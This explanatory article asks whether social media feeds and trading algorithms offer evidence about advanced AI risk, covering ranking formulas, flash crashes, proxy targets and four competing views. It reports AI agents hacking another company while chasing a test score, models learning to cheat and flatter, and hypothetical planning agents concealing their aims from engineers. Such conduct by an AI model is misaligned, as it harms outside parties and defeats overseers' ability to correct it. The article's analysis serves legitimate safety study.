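# Recommender systems, trading algorithms and social media as evidence about advanced AI

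## What the deployed systems do and how they could be evidence

Recommender systems are programs that choose and order the items each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok use them to fill their feeds, and online shops and film services use them too. Trading algorithms are programs that place and cancel orders in financial markets without a person approving each one. Companies have run both kinds of program at the scale of whole societies for more than a decade. Recommender systems are optimized for clicks and minutes watched, and trading algorithms for profit or low trading costs, all of which a computer can measure.

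Social media feeds and trading algorithms give people who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) evidence from systems in real use. Much of what they know about how advanced systems might fail comes from theory, simulations and laboratory tests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cites social media as a case in which AI has already pursued the wrong objective. Other researchers think that feeds and trading programs have little in common with the systems that worry him.

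### How a feed ranks posts

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan surveyed the big platforms in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) and found that they rank posts by much the same method. The fullest public example is X, formerly Twitter, which published the working code and numerical settings of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists many of the settings.

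No platform can feasibly run its best model on every post for every user, so a step that takes less computation first cuts the pool to a manageable number of candidates. On feeds built around followed accounts, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the candidates are mostly posts those accounts have made since the user last logged in. Other feeds search more widely, using a simpler and less accurate version of the ranking model. X does both. One component holds recent posts by followed accounts in memory. Another, according to X's code documentation (2026), turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. In 2023, Twitter (now X) had about 1,500 candidates by the time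 ranking began.

A larger model then estimates how the user would respond to each candidate. Narayanan describes this as asking how similar users responded to similar posts. X's model is a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models. It takes in the user's record of likes, replies and other actions and returns a probability for each possible response, including a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report to the moderators. X's engineers no longer write features by hand to capture what makes a post relevant, because the model learns this from users' behaviour. Predictions for any one person are weak. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, both at identifying posts that will spread widely and at matching obscure posts to the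 few people who want them.

The probabilities go into a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

The company sets the weights. In the August release, X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. As Antipov explains, the weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the counts of likes and reports. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. The average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so at average values the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

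In 2018 Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions", in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. An example with invented posts and probabilities shows how much the ranking depends on these weights. Suppose that Facebook ranks only by likes and reshares, and that one user has two candidate posts, a friend's holiday photograph and a stranger's angry claim about a politician. The model gives the photograph a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reshare, and the angry post a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare. The angry post ranks first with the 2018 weight, and the photograph ranks first with the 2020 weight.

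| Weights | Holiday photograph | Angry post | Top of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reshare 30 | 0.20 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.260 | 0.06 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.360 | Angry post |
| Like 1, reshare 1.5 | 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.002 = 0.203 | 0.06 + 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.075 | Holiday photograph |

The order flips at a reshare weight of 17.5. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both rows. (Facebook's real formula also counted comments and reactions, and adjusted the result for how close the user was to the poster.)

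The platform first ranks posts by score, then adjusts the ranking. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of the code, reports that the second post keeps 62.5% of its score. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. Some adjustments have more to do with the company's business than with the reader. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), notes that in the code Twitter released in 2023, a paid subscription could double an author's score among users who did not follow the author and quadruple it among followers.

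Engineers keep changing these systems and use experiments to decide which changes to keep. In an A/B test, the platform gives a new version of the ranking to a random sample of users, leaves a control group on the old one and compares, for instance, how many people in each group open the app on a given day. Short tests can mislead. Narayanan cites a Facebook experiment in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Engineers cannot test most changes for that long. A/B tests also cannot measure a harm that affects everyone at once, such as damage to democracy, because it affects the control group too.

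The measure a company uses to compare versions of a feed matters as much as the weights in the ranking score. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to demote the kind of posts that surveyed users had called "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version. Engagement can therefore influence a feed both through the score and through the company's choice of which changes to deploy.

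Even a release as large as X's gives outsiders only part of the information they would like. The company withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026). It is also hard to predict how an algorithm will behave from its code without the data. Narayanan argued of the 2023 release, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave far more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Published weights show what a feed optimizes but not how it affects people.

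### How an electronic market matches trades

Many exchanges match trades through an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Suppose buyers are offering $10.00 a share for 300 shares, $9.99 for another 200, $9.90 for another 100 and $9.50 for 300 more. If a trader orders the immediate sale of 600 shares, the order uses up the first three offers, and the last shares sell at $9.90, 1% below the starting price. If half of the demand at each of the top three prices disappears before the order arrives, the last shares sell at $9.50, a fall of 5%.

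Liquidity is the ease of trading at close to the current price, and in the example the first book has more of it. Much of the liquidity in a real market comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the small gap between the two prices. They risk losing money if the price moves while they hold the shares, so when prices move sharply they have good reason to offer worse terms or withdraw. Liquidity can therefore disappear when other traders most need it.

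A pension fund that sold a million shares all at once would drive the price down sharply, so it uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small trades according to a rule, such as a fixed number of shares a minute or a fixed fraction of recent trading volume. Only some of these rules include a minimum price. High-frequency trading programs instead send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second or less, hold what they buy only briefly and make a tiny profit on each of many trades. Many high-frequency firms act as market makers. Nobody can supervise individual trades at that speed, which is one reason for circuit breakers, rules that halt or limit trading when prices move too far too fast.

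In a market, many programs with different owners and aims together produce the price, so nothing there corresponds to the feed's single score. This is as true on calm days as it was during the US crash of May 2010.

### Proxy targets, Goodhart's law and misaligned optimization

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers or users want. The usual example is engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, comments and return visits. A platform company may want revenue, contented users and perhaps a civil public debate, but none of those goals determines which post to show one person at one moment. The system can use clicks to make that choice because it gets that kind of feedback on every post in the feed.

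According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being a good measure once it is used as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Clicks, for example, were a fair sign of interest as long as little depended on them. Once recommenders ranked by expected clicks, publishers had a reason to write clickbait, and the link between clicks and interest weakened. YouTube ranked by click-through rate until 2012, when a flood of misleading and sexualized thumbnails led the company to switch to watch time. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, warn that such a switch may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that gives no threshold at which a proxy fails, and a mediocre proxy can work for years if it is optimized only lightly.

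*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a social network in which the proxy, engagement, diverges from the goal, cooperation. Users play a game with their neighbours in which each player either cooperates or cheats. A user with a cheating neighbour tries to replace that neighbour, a recommender proposes the replacement, and each replacement counts as engagement. A recommender that always proposed cheaters produced the most engagement, and one that always proposed cooperators produced the least, since contented users stop looking for replacements. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement generally left the simulated society worse off than recommenders trained to raise cooperation, though not in every case.

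Misaligned optimization is the effective pursuit of a target that departs from what the people concerned want. This excludes a program that has a poor target but makes no progress towards it, and one that has a good target but a bug. Each claim of misalignment needs to specify who the people concerned are. Stray and colleagues define the problem of aligning recommenders in terms of users, system designers and society as a whole, and those groups can want incompatible things. A feed might serve shareholders but not users. A high-frequency trading program that makes money does what its owner wants, regardless of its effect on other traders.

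Worries about advanced AI are mostly about general agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps across many kinds of task. X's ranking model is not a general agent. It scores each post for one viewer, and X designed it so that the other posts being ranked cannot affect the score. It does not write posts, set its own weights or act outside the feed.

### Three ways of being evidence

First, a deployed system could be an instance of the same failure feared from advanced AI. A feed that maximizes engagement against its users' interests would then already be misaligned AI, and a more capable system would do the same with greater reach. Supporting this claim requires showing that the harm occurred, that pursuit of the target caused it rather than users' own tastes or the company's commercial decisions, and that the failure people fear from general agents is the same in kind. The last point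 is hard to show because some of those fears concern agents that conceal their aims or resist correction, and a model that only estimates the probability of a like shows little comparable behavior.

A feed can also demonstrate a mechanism that may recur in advanced AI, even if the two systems are otherwise different. For example, optimizing a feed for clicks can lead to clickbait, and the same mechanism could recur if the conditions it depends on hold again. Carvalho's simulation supports the view that this mechanism exists in principle, but field evidence is needed to determine whether the effect is large enough to matter. The remaining dispute is whether the conditions will hold. Clickbait requires publishers who adapt to the ranking, and an agent that works alone on a task has no publishers, although its own search for a high score might have the same effect.

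How institutions respond to failures is also evidence, and it would be informative even if advanced AI failed in ways that no feed ever has. Stray and colleagues find a common pattern in how companies repair recommenders, which they call "fundamentally reactive": designers notice a bad outcome and name it, build a way to detect it, and adjust the ranking. Each round takes months if not years, and the problems most visible to designers get attention first. Facebook, for example, introduced a metric that gave weight to reshares in 2018, realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and cut the reshare weight in 2020. Comments kept a high weight, and Narayanan suspects that the repair simply moved the advantage to posts that provoke arguments, though he says that only further internal documents could settle it. How much this history predicts about AI companies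 depends on whether they and their regulators take the danger more seriously than anyone took the danger of a news feed in 2018.

Misaligned optimization, runaway dynamics and flash crashes are also separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the others. In runaway dynamics, each step makes the next one larger until something outside the process intervenes, as when falling prices trigger sales that push prices lower still. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. A clerk who types an extra zero into a sell order can cause a flash crash in a thin market without any feedback or mistaken target. A feed can serve its users badly for years without the problem growing. Sales can trigger further sales while every program in the market does exactly what its owner asked. To show misaligned optimization, a researcher has to compare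 what the system pursued with what some group of people wanted. To show runaway dynamics, the researcher needs a sequence of events in which each step demonstrably enlarged the next. The price record is enough to show that a flash crash happened, but it does not establish the cause.

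## Four views of what these systems show about advanced AI

People who cite feeds and trading programs as evidence about advanced AI disagree about what went wrong. Stuart Russell considers feeds to be misaligned AI already. Researchers who study groups of AI systems conclude from the flash crashes that a whole market can fail even when every program in it works as its owner intended. Critics of the technology industry blame companies that put profit first. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks recommenders provide little evidence about the systems that worry him. Some writers hold more than one of these views, but each view leads to a different idea of what to fix.

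### Feeds as misaligned AI

Russell makes his case in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how to build capable machines that people can control. He writes that platforms typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. The obvious way to do this is to learn what each user likes and show more of it. Russell thinks an algorithm can get more clicks by changing what the user likes.

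This step treats the user as part of the algorithm's environment. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, observes how they alter its environment and learns which bring the most reward. A chess program learns to alter the position on the board. By the same logic, a feed rewarded for clicks learns to alter the user's mind. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or the program having a concept of a mind.

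Russell's argument also requires that some users click more than others, because otherwise the algorithm would gain nothing by changing them. He says predictable users click more, since a feed that can predict their clicks accurately can show them items they will click on. He claims that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gains by making its users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism and perhaps the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. He asks readers to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do if a few lines of code could do this with some human help.

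A hypothetical example shows how a feed could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a user sees ten posts a day and clicks on two. Twenty days of partisan posts, with only one click a day, would turn the user into a partisan who then clicks on four posts a day. Over 100 days, a feed that matches the user's current tastes gets 200 clicks, while a feed that uses the first twenty days to convert the user gets 20 + 80 × 4 = 340.

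Only some systems would look for the second strategy. Engineers train a myopic system to maximize only the immediate response. It would not start the conversion plan, because the plan loses a click on the first day. It could still change users by accident, since what people click on today may affect what they want tomorrow. Russell's argument therefore depends on whether a feed's training gives it credit for later clicks.

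The gain also has to be large enough for the system to detect. Changing a person's politics is hard, and the extra clicks could easily be too few to distinguish from ordinary variation in behavior, while showing people what they already like gets clicks immediately. Users can also become more predictable without a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants that is caused by what a system showed the user. Someone who discovers a woodworking channel on YouTube may predictably click on its next ten videos, but may have wanted such videos all along. The same logic applies outside politics. If devoted football fans are as predictable as political extremists, there is as much reason to expect a feed to produce football fans.

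Russell's last step, from the feed to the really intelligent algorithm, assumes that the harm comes from the algorithm's objective. A more capable system would understand its users better, but as long as its objective was clicks, it would use that understanding to get clicks. This argument is theoretical, so its strength doesn't depend on whether any feed has harmed anyone. Feeds are real-world evidence for it only if they actually steered their users.

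Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science communicator, gave another reason to take recommenders seriously. Many people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work that people do, accept the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Their standard example is a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips. Hoang argued that people who accept this thesis should judge a recommender by how good it is at maximizing, even if its task looks trivial. He said that companies had put far more money and computing power into recommenders than into GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He added that nobody can know what such a system has learned from its data, since YouTube alone received 500 hours of new video every minute.

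The spending comparison is old, and new figures would not prove the point either. The orthogonality thesis, if true, means that a highly capable system could have a trivial goal, but not that a system with a trivial goal and a large budget is highly capable. Money spent on predicting clicks may only improve click prediction. AGI could by definition do everything a recommender does and much more, so a person can consistently fear AGI without worrying about YouTube.

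Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made a more practical case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), addressed to effective altruists, people who look for the most useful ways to do good. They proposed that researchers work on recommenders partly as practice for AGI. A recommender that served its users well would have to learn what they would want if they had more information and more time to think, and so would AGI. The recommender would also have to withstand attacks from groups such as intelligence agencies and marketing firms, which already try to manipulate Facebook and Google Search with resources that no internal test team can match. Because billions of people use these systems, researchers would find out quickly which ideas fail.

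Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on the big platforms, or 100 million years of human life per year. If better recommenders improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. They also guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for AGI. Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and the two gave a 30% chance that their model was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis.

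In October 2021, after criticism from Shah, Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They said, correctly, that their main argument did not strongly depend on this evidence, since a feed can be a useful place to practice even if it has done little damage. But they also worried that practice could mislead, because methods that work on recommenders might stop working above some level of capability, after the public had learned to trust those methods.

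Russell would lose most of his field evidence if researchers compared a recommender that gets credit for later clicks with one that gets credit only for immediate clicks, and found that both groups of users ended up wanting the same things. That result would not count against the proposal to practice on recommenders. A record of methods that improved feeds but did nothing for language models would.

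### Failures without a faulty part

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this flash crash as their best-known example of a feedback loop among automated traders. They note that later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not start it.

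A feedback loop arises when a system's output becomes part of its input. Suppose several owners run the same trading program, which sells shares whenever the price falls. Each copy sells enough to push the price down by a further tenth of the fall that triggered it. If the price drops by 1% for some outside reason, a single copy adds a fall of 0.1%, then reacts to that with another 0.01%, and so on, for a total of about 1.11%. With n copies, each fall is n/10 times the size of the last. As long as n is below ten, the falls shrink and add up to 1% ÷ (1 − n/10), ignoring compounding.

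| Copies of the program | Size of each round relative to the last | Total fall after a 1% drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 11 | 1.1 | No limit until something stops it |

An engineer who tests one copy by itself sees it turn a 1% fall into a 1.11% fall and has no reason to object. The eleventh copy is identical to the first, so the runaway dynamics come from the number of copies, and checking the programs one at a time will not reveal them.

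Hammond and colleagues think that groups of advanced AI agents will produce many more failures of this type. They exclude risks that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, so they don't cover Russell's problem. The remaining failures depend on the agents' goals. Agents may fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, and they may come into conflict when their goals differ. In a market, they may cooperate when the public wants them to compete. Two agents can end up in conflict even if each perfectly serves the company that owns it, when the companies' interests are opposed.

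Learning adds another problem. Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns from experience how valuable each action is. Under modest conditions, a program that learns this way alone will settle on the best strategy, but several programs using it against one another may keep adjusting to each other's strategies and never settle. Hammond and colleagues cite auctions in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid, a rule that rewards bidders for bidding what the item is really worth to them. Automated bidders in these auctions can fail to settle on their true values, so the auction no longer produces the honest bids it was designed to produce.

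The report gives two reasons why more capable agents might make matters worse. Competition favors agents that act much faster than the people who oversee them, who then have less time to react. A few large AI models may also come to make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly independent agents, which could then all sell at once for the same reason. Most of the evidence for these claims still comes from small, abstract games with simple programs. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had seen chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems of the day.

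Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, extend the concern to personal assistants. An assistant that pursues its user's interests will sometimes compete with other people's assistants, which may leave everyone worse off. They want researchers to give cooperation among assistants the same priority as each assistant's loyalty to its user. Studying cooperation requires data on whole societies, which are much harder to collect than data on one user and one assistant.

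*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, imagines such a failure in July 2028. A bug disables a large internet provider. Its customers' AI agents rush to rent servers from other providers, whose agents mistake the surge for a cyberattack and block them. Companies switch on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. The essay compares the result to a flash crash across every networked system, with each agent "doing exactly what it's meant to". The essay acknowledges that the story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a chain is likely. It shows how a cascade could spread from one industry to another, unlike the crash of 2010.

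*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that would take years. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to labor. People can vote or boycott a company, but they also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, that influence would shrink even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that did not. Wealth from AI could then buy political influence, which would make it harder for people to regain theirs.

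In this argument, recommenders are an early sign. Kulveit and colleagues write that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that more capable systems could find and exploit human weaknesses more efficiently. They also point to people who make videos and posts to suit the quirks of an algorithm. In their account, harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that ruined the people who held it eventually stopped spreading because too few people were left to pass it on. AI systems that create and pass on culture among themselves would remove this limit. Today's feeds have not removed it, since a post that no person clicks on does not spread. The flash crash is an even weaker precedent for this slow failure, because prices mostly recovered and people could still halt trading.

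The argument that systems can fail without a faulty part would be weaker if investigators traced each crash to one defective program and found that fixing it would have prevented the crash. It would also be weaker if markets had not become less stable as automated traders multiplied. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be weaker if AI had taken over most of the work in an industry or country and ordinary people had kept their influence there.

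### Companies in pursuit of profit

Justin Rosenstein helped create Facebook's like button as a young engineer there. In *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (Rosenstein, 2026), he recalls hoping it would help friends connect. He blames "economic misalignment" for the company turning the button into a device for holding attention, arguing that addiction is more profitable than connection. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a $17 billion settlement in a trial over social media addiction and promised to stop showing minors how many likes they get.

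Rosenstein separates this from the technical problem most AI safety researchers work on, the gap between what people ask a machine for and what they get. His example is someone who asks for a clean house and comes home to find it flooded with bleach. He thinks solving that problem would not be enough, because companies would ask a perfectly obedient AI for whatever the economy rewards. He sees the same pattern in industries without clever algorithms. The United States, he writes, spends 30 times as much on managing disease as on keeping people healthy, because treatment is profitable and prevention is not. He argues that corporations have been optimizing revenue in ways that harm the public since the nineteenth century, and that AI would make them better at it.

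The publisher Tim O'Reilly had made a similar argument in a 2024 interview with Project Syndicate. He said that American capitalism puts shareholder returns above everything else, and that rules for AI will get little more than lip service until people confront that.

Facebook's decision to weaken the model that demoted posts "bad for the world" fits this account well. Managers, not the software, compared two versions of a feed and accepted less benefit to users and the public in exchange for more visits. Russell could answer that the managers were also optimizing a proxy target. But a better method for specifying targets will not help much if the people in charge know that the target is causing harm and keep it anyway.

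The media scholar Nick Couldry goes further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He argues that misalignment with human life is inevitable when companies develop very powerful computation almost entirely for economic ends, which for him include national competition as well as profit. He says that the fears of AI safety researchers rest on careful argument. His main evidence is a September 2026 post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who warned that the company was losing the ability to check its models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki nonetheless proposed only to pace the work on self-improving AI, because such work "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier". Couldry thinks that any reasonable world would have stopped at that point, and that OpenAI did not because of competition.

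Three weeks later, as Couldry acknowledges, OpenAI withdrew a model that it had planned to release. He doubts that companies will show the same restraint under greater pressure, such as just before a stock market flotation. One withdrawn model does not refute his claim of inevitability, but a series of such decisions, at real cost to the companies, would be hard to reconcile with it.

The economist Daron Acemoglu also blames companies, but more for bad engineering than for the profit motive. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), published by Social Europe, he argues that AI laboratories train their models to score well on crude measures such as user approval, engagement and the share of simple tasks completed, which teaches the models to cheat and flatter. He sees the same narrow metrics and hurry to grow in the history of social media, and he interprets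 the 2026 incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies the same way. He compares what the laboratories have built to a car with an impressive engine and faulty brakes, and he finds no compelling evidence that better trained and better monitored models would escape human control.

Acemoglu suspects part of the problem comes from retraining one large model for task after task. Each round adds a skill and may distort the model's behavior elsewhere, although he says nobody can know this for sure. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that do one job, such as legal work.

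The history of feeds supports his diagnosis better than it supports this remedy. Confining a model to one job might keep its faults from spreading to other jobs, but a recommender is already a narrow system with one job, and feeds still went wrong at it. Publishers gamed YouTube's click-through rate even though it was about as simple as a metric can be.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, want people to distinguish faults in the technology from faults in the political and economic system around it. They think gaps in that system are the main influence on how companies develop and use AI. Comparing feeds with different owners could test the distinction. A cooperative with no shareholders, for example, might run a feed for its members and rank posts by predicted clicks because clicks are easy to count. If its members suffered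 the same harms as Facebook's users, profit would not be necessary for those harms, and Rosenstein's and Couldry's views would be weaker. If a profitable company stopped ranking posts by predicted clicks and the harms went away, the result would support Acemoglu's diagnosis over Couldry's.

### Little to learn about general agents

Shah set out his doubts in a short 2021 post, partly in reply to Vendrov and Nixon. He wrote that the core of the alignment problem is that an AI system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations its designers have not seen before. Because recommenders do not do this, he expected few lessons to carry over from feeds to AGI. He thought that anyone who wanted to solve the alignment problem should work on it directly.

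The objection holds even if feeds have done great harm. A ranking model chooses among posts that other people wrote. When Facebook cut the weight of reshares, the ranker did not resist the change, because a ranker has no way to represent changes to itself. An agent that plans might work out that it will score lower if engineers change its target, and then hide what it is doing. Years of experience with feeds have not tested that danger. On this reasoning, calling both problems "misalignment" makes them sound more alike than they are.

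A partial reply is that a system that gets credit for later clicks could learn the conversion strategy in Russell's argument without forming a plan, because that sequence of posts led to more clicks from many earlier users. To the user, this would look like planning. But the feed needs a great many trials to find the strategy, and engineers can in principle notice the pattern while it forms. A capable agent might think of the strategy in a new situation, the first time it would be useful. Shah's phrase about new situations therefore matters more to his argument than the word "deliberately", which invites a dispute about whether machines have intentions.

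Shah also questioned the harms themselves, pointing out that many of the supposed problems existed before recommenders did. He discussed a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media. The interviewer had observed that WhatsApp, which could serve as a rough control group because it had neither advertisements nor a recommender, also had bad outcomes. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, as though this supported his case. Harris also took changes at technology companies as proof that the critics had been right. Shah answered that companies may change in response to public anger whether or not it is justified.

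WhatsApp is a poor control group because it differs from Facebook in many ways besides ranking. Its troubles show that a platform can do damage without a recommender, but not how much damage a recommender adds. Shah's own position was "who knows if there's a major problem with recommender systems or not". He thought that theories about technologies used by billions of people deserved little more credit than random guesses if they came without data. When a commenter argued that companies have an obvious incentive to spend billions on training systems to hold users' attention, he accepted this as a reason to investigate, but not as a reason to believe that the harm was real. He wrote that the data he had seen did not favor the theory, though better data might exist.

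He distinguished polarization as a side effect of chasing engagement from tools that people build to persuade. He was confident that people could eventually build such tools if they tried. Someone who agrees with him can take AI persuasion seriously and still deny that feeds are evidence for it.

Two kinds of discovery would count against Shah's view. One would be a deployed recommender that took steps whose only benefit came later, in circumstances unlike any in its training data. The other would be that general agents fail mainly by exploiting crude scores, with little of the concealment and long-range planning that alignment researchers fear. In that case, studying clickbait would have prepared people well for these agents. Incidents such as the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are relevant to this second possibility, because those agents pursued a test score and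 also worked out for themselves how to break into another company.

### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement between Russell and Shah is over the factual question of whether feeds have changed what their users want in order to get more clicks, or have mostly found and served wants that people already had. Rosenstein and Couldry's complaint doesn't depend on the mechanism Russell describes, in which feeds change what users want. It would still hold if a feed kept teenagers awake by giving them what they already craved and the company profited.

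Russell and the critics of profit also predict different responses when a company learns that its target is harmful. If the problem is how engineers specify targets, as Russell argues, the company should switch once it has a better one. If the problem is the company's pursuit of profit, as the critics argue, it will switch only when doing so doesn't reduce its profit. Internal documents, the company's experiments and the decisions that followed can help show which explanation is right, and the answer may differ from one decision to another.

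In the case of markets, the dispute is over whether repairing any single program would have prevented a crash. If so, the flash crash was comparable to an ordinary software fault. Otherwise, it would support Hammond and colleagues, and a large danger would remain even if Russell's problem of building an AI system that pursues what its user wants were solved. Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient.

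People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about what they imply for advanced AI. Russell concludes that a more intelligent system with the same target would do more harm. Shah thinks that the ability to plan in new situations changes the kind of failure, so extrapolating from feeds does not reliably predict how advanced AI would fail. Acemoglu expects the same mistakes with metrics to do more harm because the systems are more capable, but he does not expect better trained and monitored systems to escape control. Evidence from feeds alone cannot show which of these three views is right, because no feed plans in the way that Shah has in mind. Language-model agents can provide a more direct test, because they do plan and engineers train many of them on scores that resemble the old proxies.

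## Whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in the company that set its target

A feed can harm people even if everyone who builds it means well. The harm requires only a target that leaves out something people value and a limit on how much the feed can provide at once. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this mathematically and proved the conditions under which the harm must follow. Facebook's record is harder to interpret, because people there noticed problems and managers decided which to fix.

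### How an incomplete target does harm

The model has a designer and a machine. The designer cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but cannot list them all, so the machine's target names only some. The attributes draw on a shared resource, such as users' attention or space on a screen. Once the resource runs out, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine raises its target by any route the limit allows, which can reduce the omitted attributes as a side effect because nothing in the target protects them.

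Two attributes are enough to show the effect. Suppose a feed produces engagement x and well-being y, and x + y cannot exceed 10. Its value to the designer is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either attribute adds less value than the one before. The feed starts at x = 2 and y = 3, and its target is engagement alone.

| Point | Engagement | Well-being | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 3.15 |
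| Spare capacity runs out | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Engagement at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

Until engagement reaches 7, the feed is using spare capacity, so well-being stays at 3 and value rises. After that, each further unit of engagement reduces well-being by one unit, and value falls almost back to where it began. An engineer who watched only engagement would see it rise from 2 to 10 without falling. If the engineer had also measured value while engagement rose to 7, the results would have correctly shown that more engagement was good.

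In this example the designer ends up marginally better off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the outcome is worse, and value eventually falls below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for instance, if each attribute yields less and less value for the resources it uses, as the square roots ensure here. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, and in the example well-being cannot go below zero. If it could, as when users become ill, and each unit below zero subtracted 1 from the value, then at x = 12 and y = −2 the value would be 1.46, less than half of what it was at the start.

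The proof doesn't depend on how the machine searches. If the machine reaches a stable state, every attribute omitted from its target must be at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to score higher on its target. But the proof doesn't establish how long this takes. A real feed might run for years on spare capacity, or its engineers might change the target long before the harm outweighs the benefit.

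Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, meaningful interactions, diverse content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer chooses revenue and meaningful interactions as the target. Total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair, so the designer can't solve the problem by choosing a more high-minded one.

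One remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant while the machine works. That would prevent the harm, but it is hard to do when the list of attributes is long and nobody has written it down. Another is for the designer to keep changing the target. At the start of the example, an extra unit of engagement adds more value than an extra unit of well-being, because there is less engagement. Once engagement passes 3, an extra unit of well-being adds more. If the designer switches the target to well-being at x = 7, the feed moves towards the best split at (5, 5), but without another intervention it continues to (0, 10), where value is back at 3.16.

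Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly switching the machine's target can keep raising value if the machine does not waste resources or change the world faster than the designer can react. The designer must also know which attributes matter most at each moment and remain able to change the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the designer wants to change it.

The model also doesn't specify who the designer is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say a machine might act on behalf of users, system designers or companies. If a company values only engagement, the target in the example is complete for that company, and the feed serves it perfectly while users lose their well-being. The mathematics is the same whether the target is incomplete or the company is indifferent to users, so telling the two apart requires evidence about what the people in charge knew and wanted. Facebook's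 change of target in 2018 has left more such evidence than most cases.

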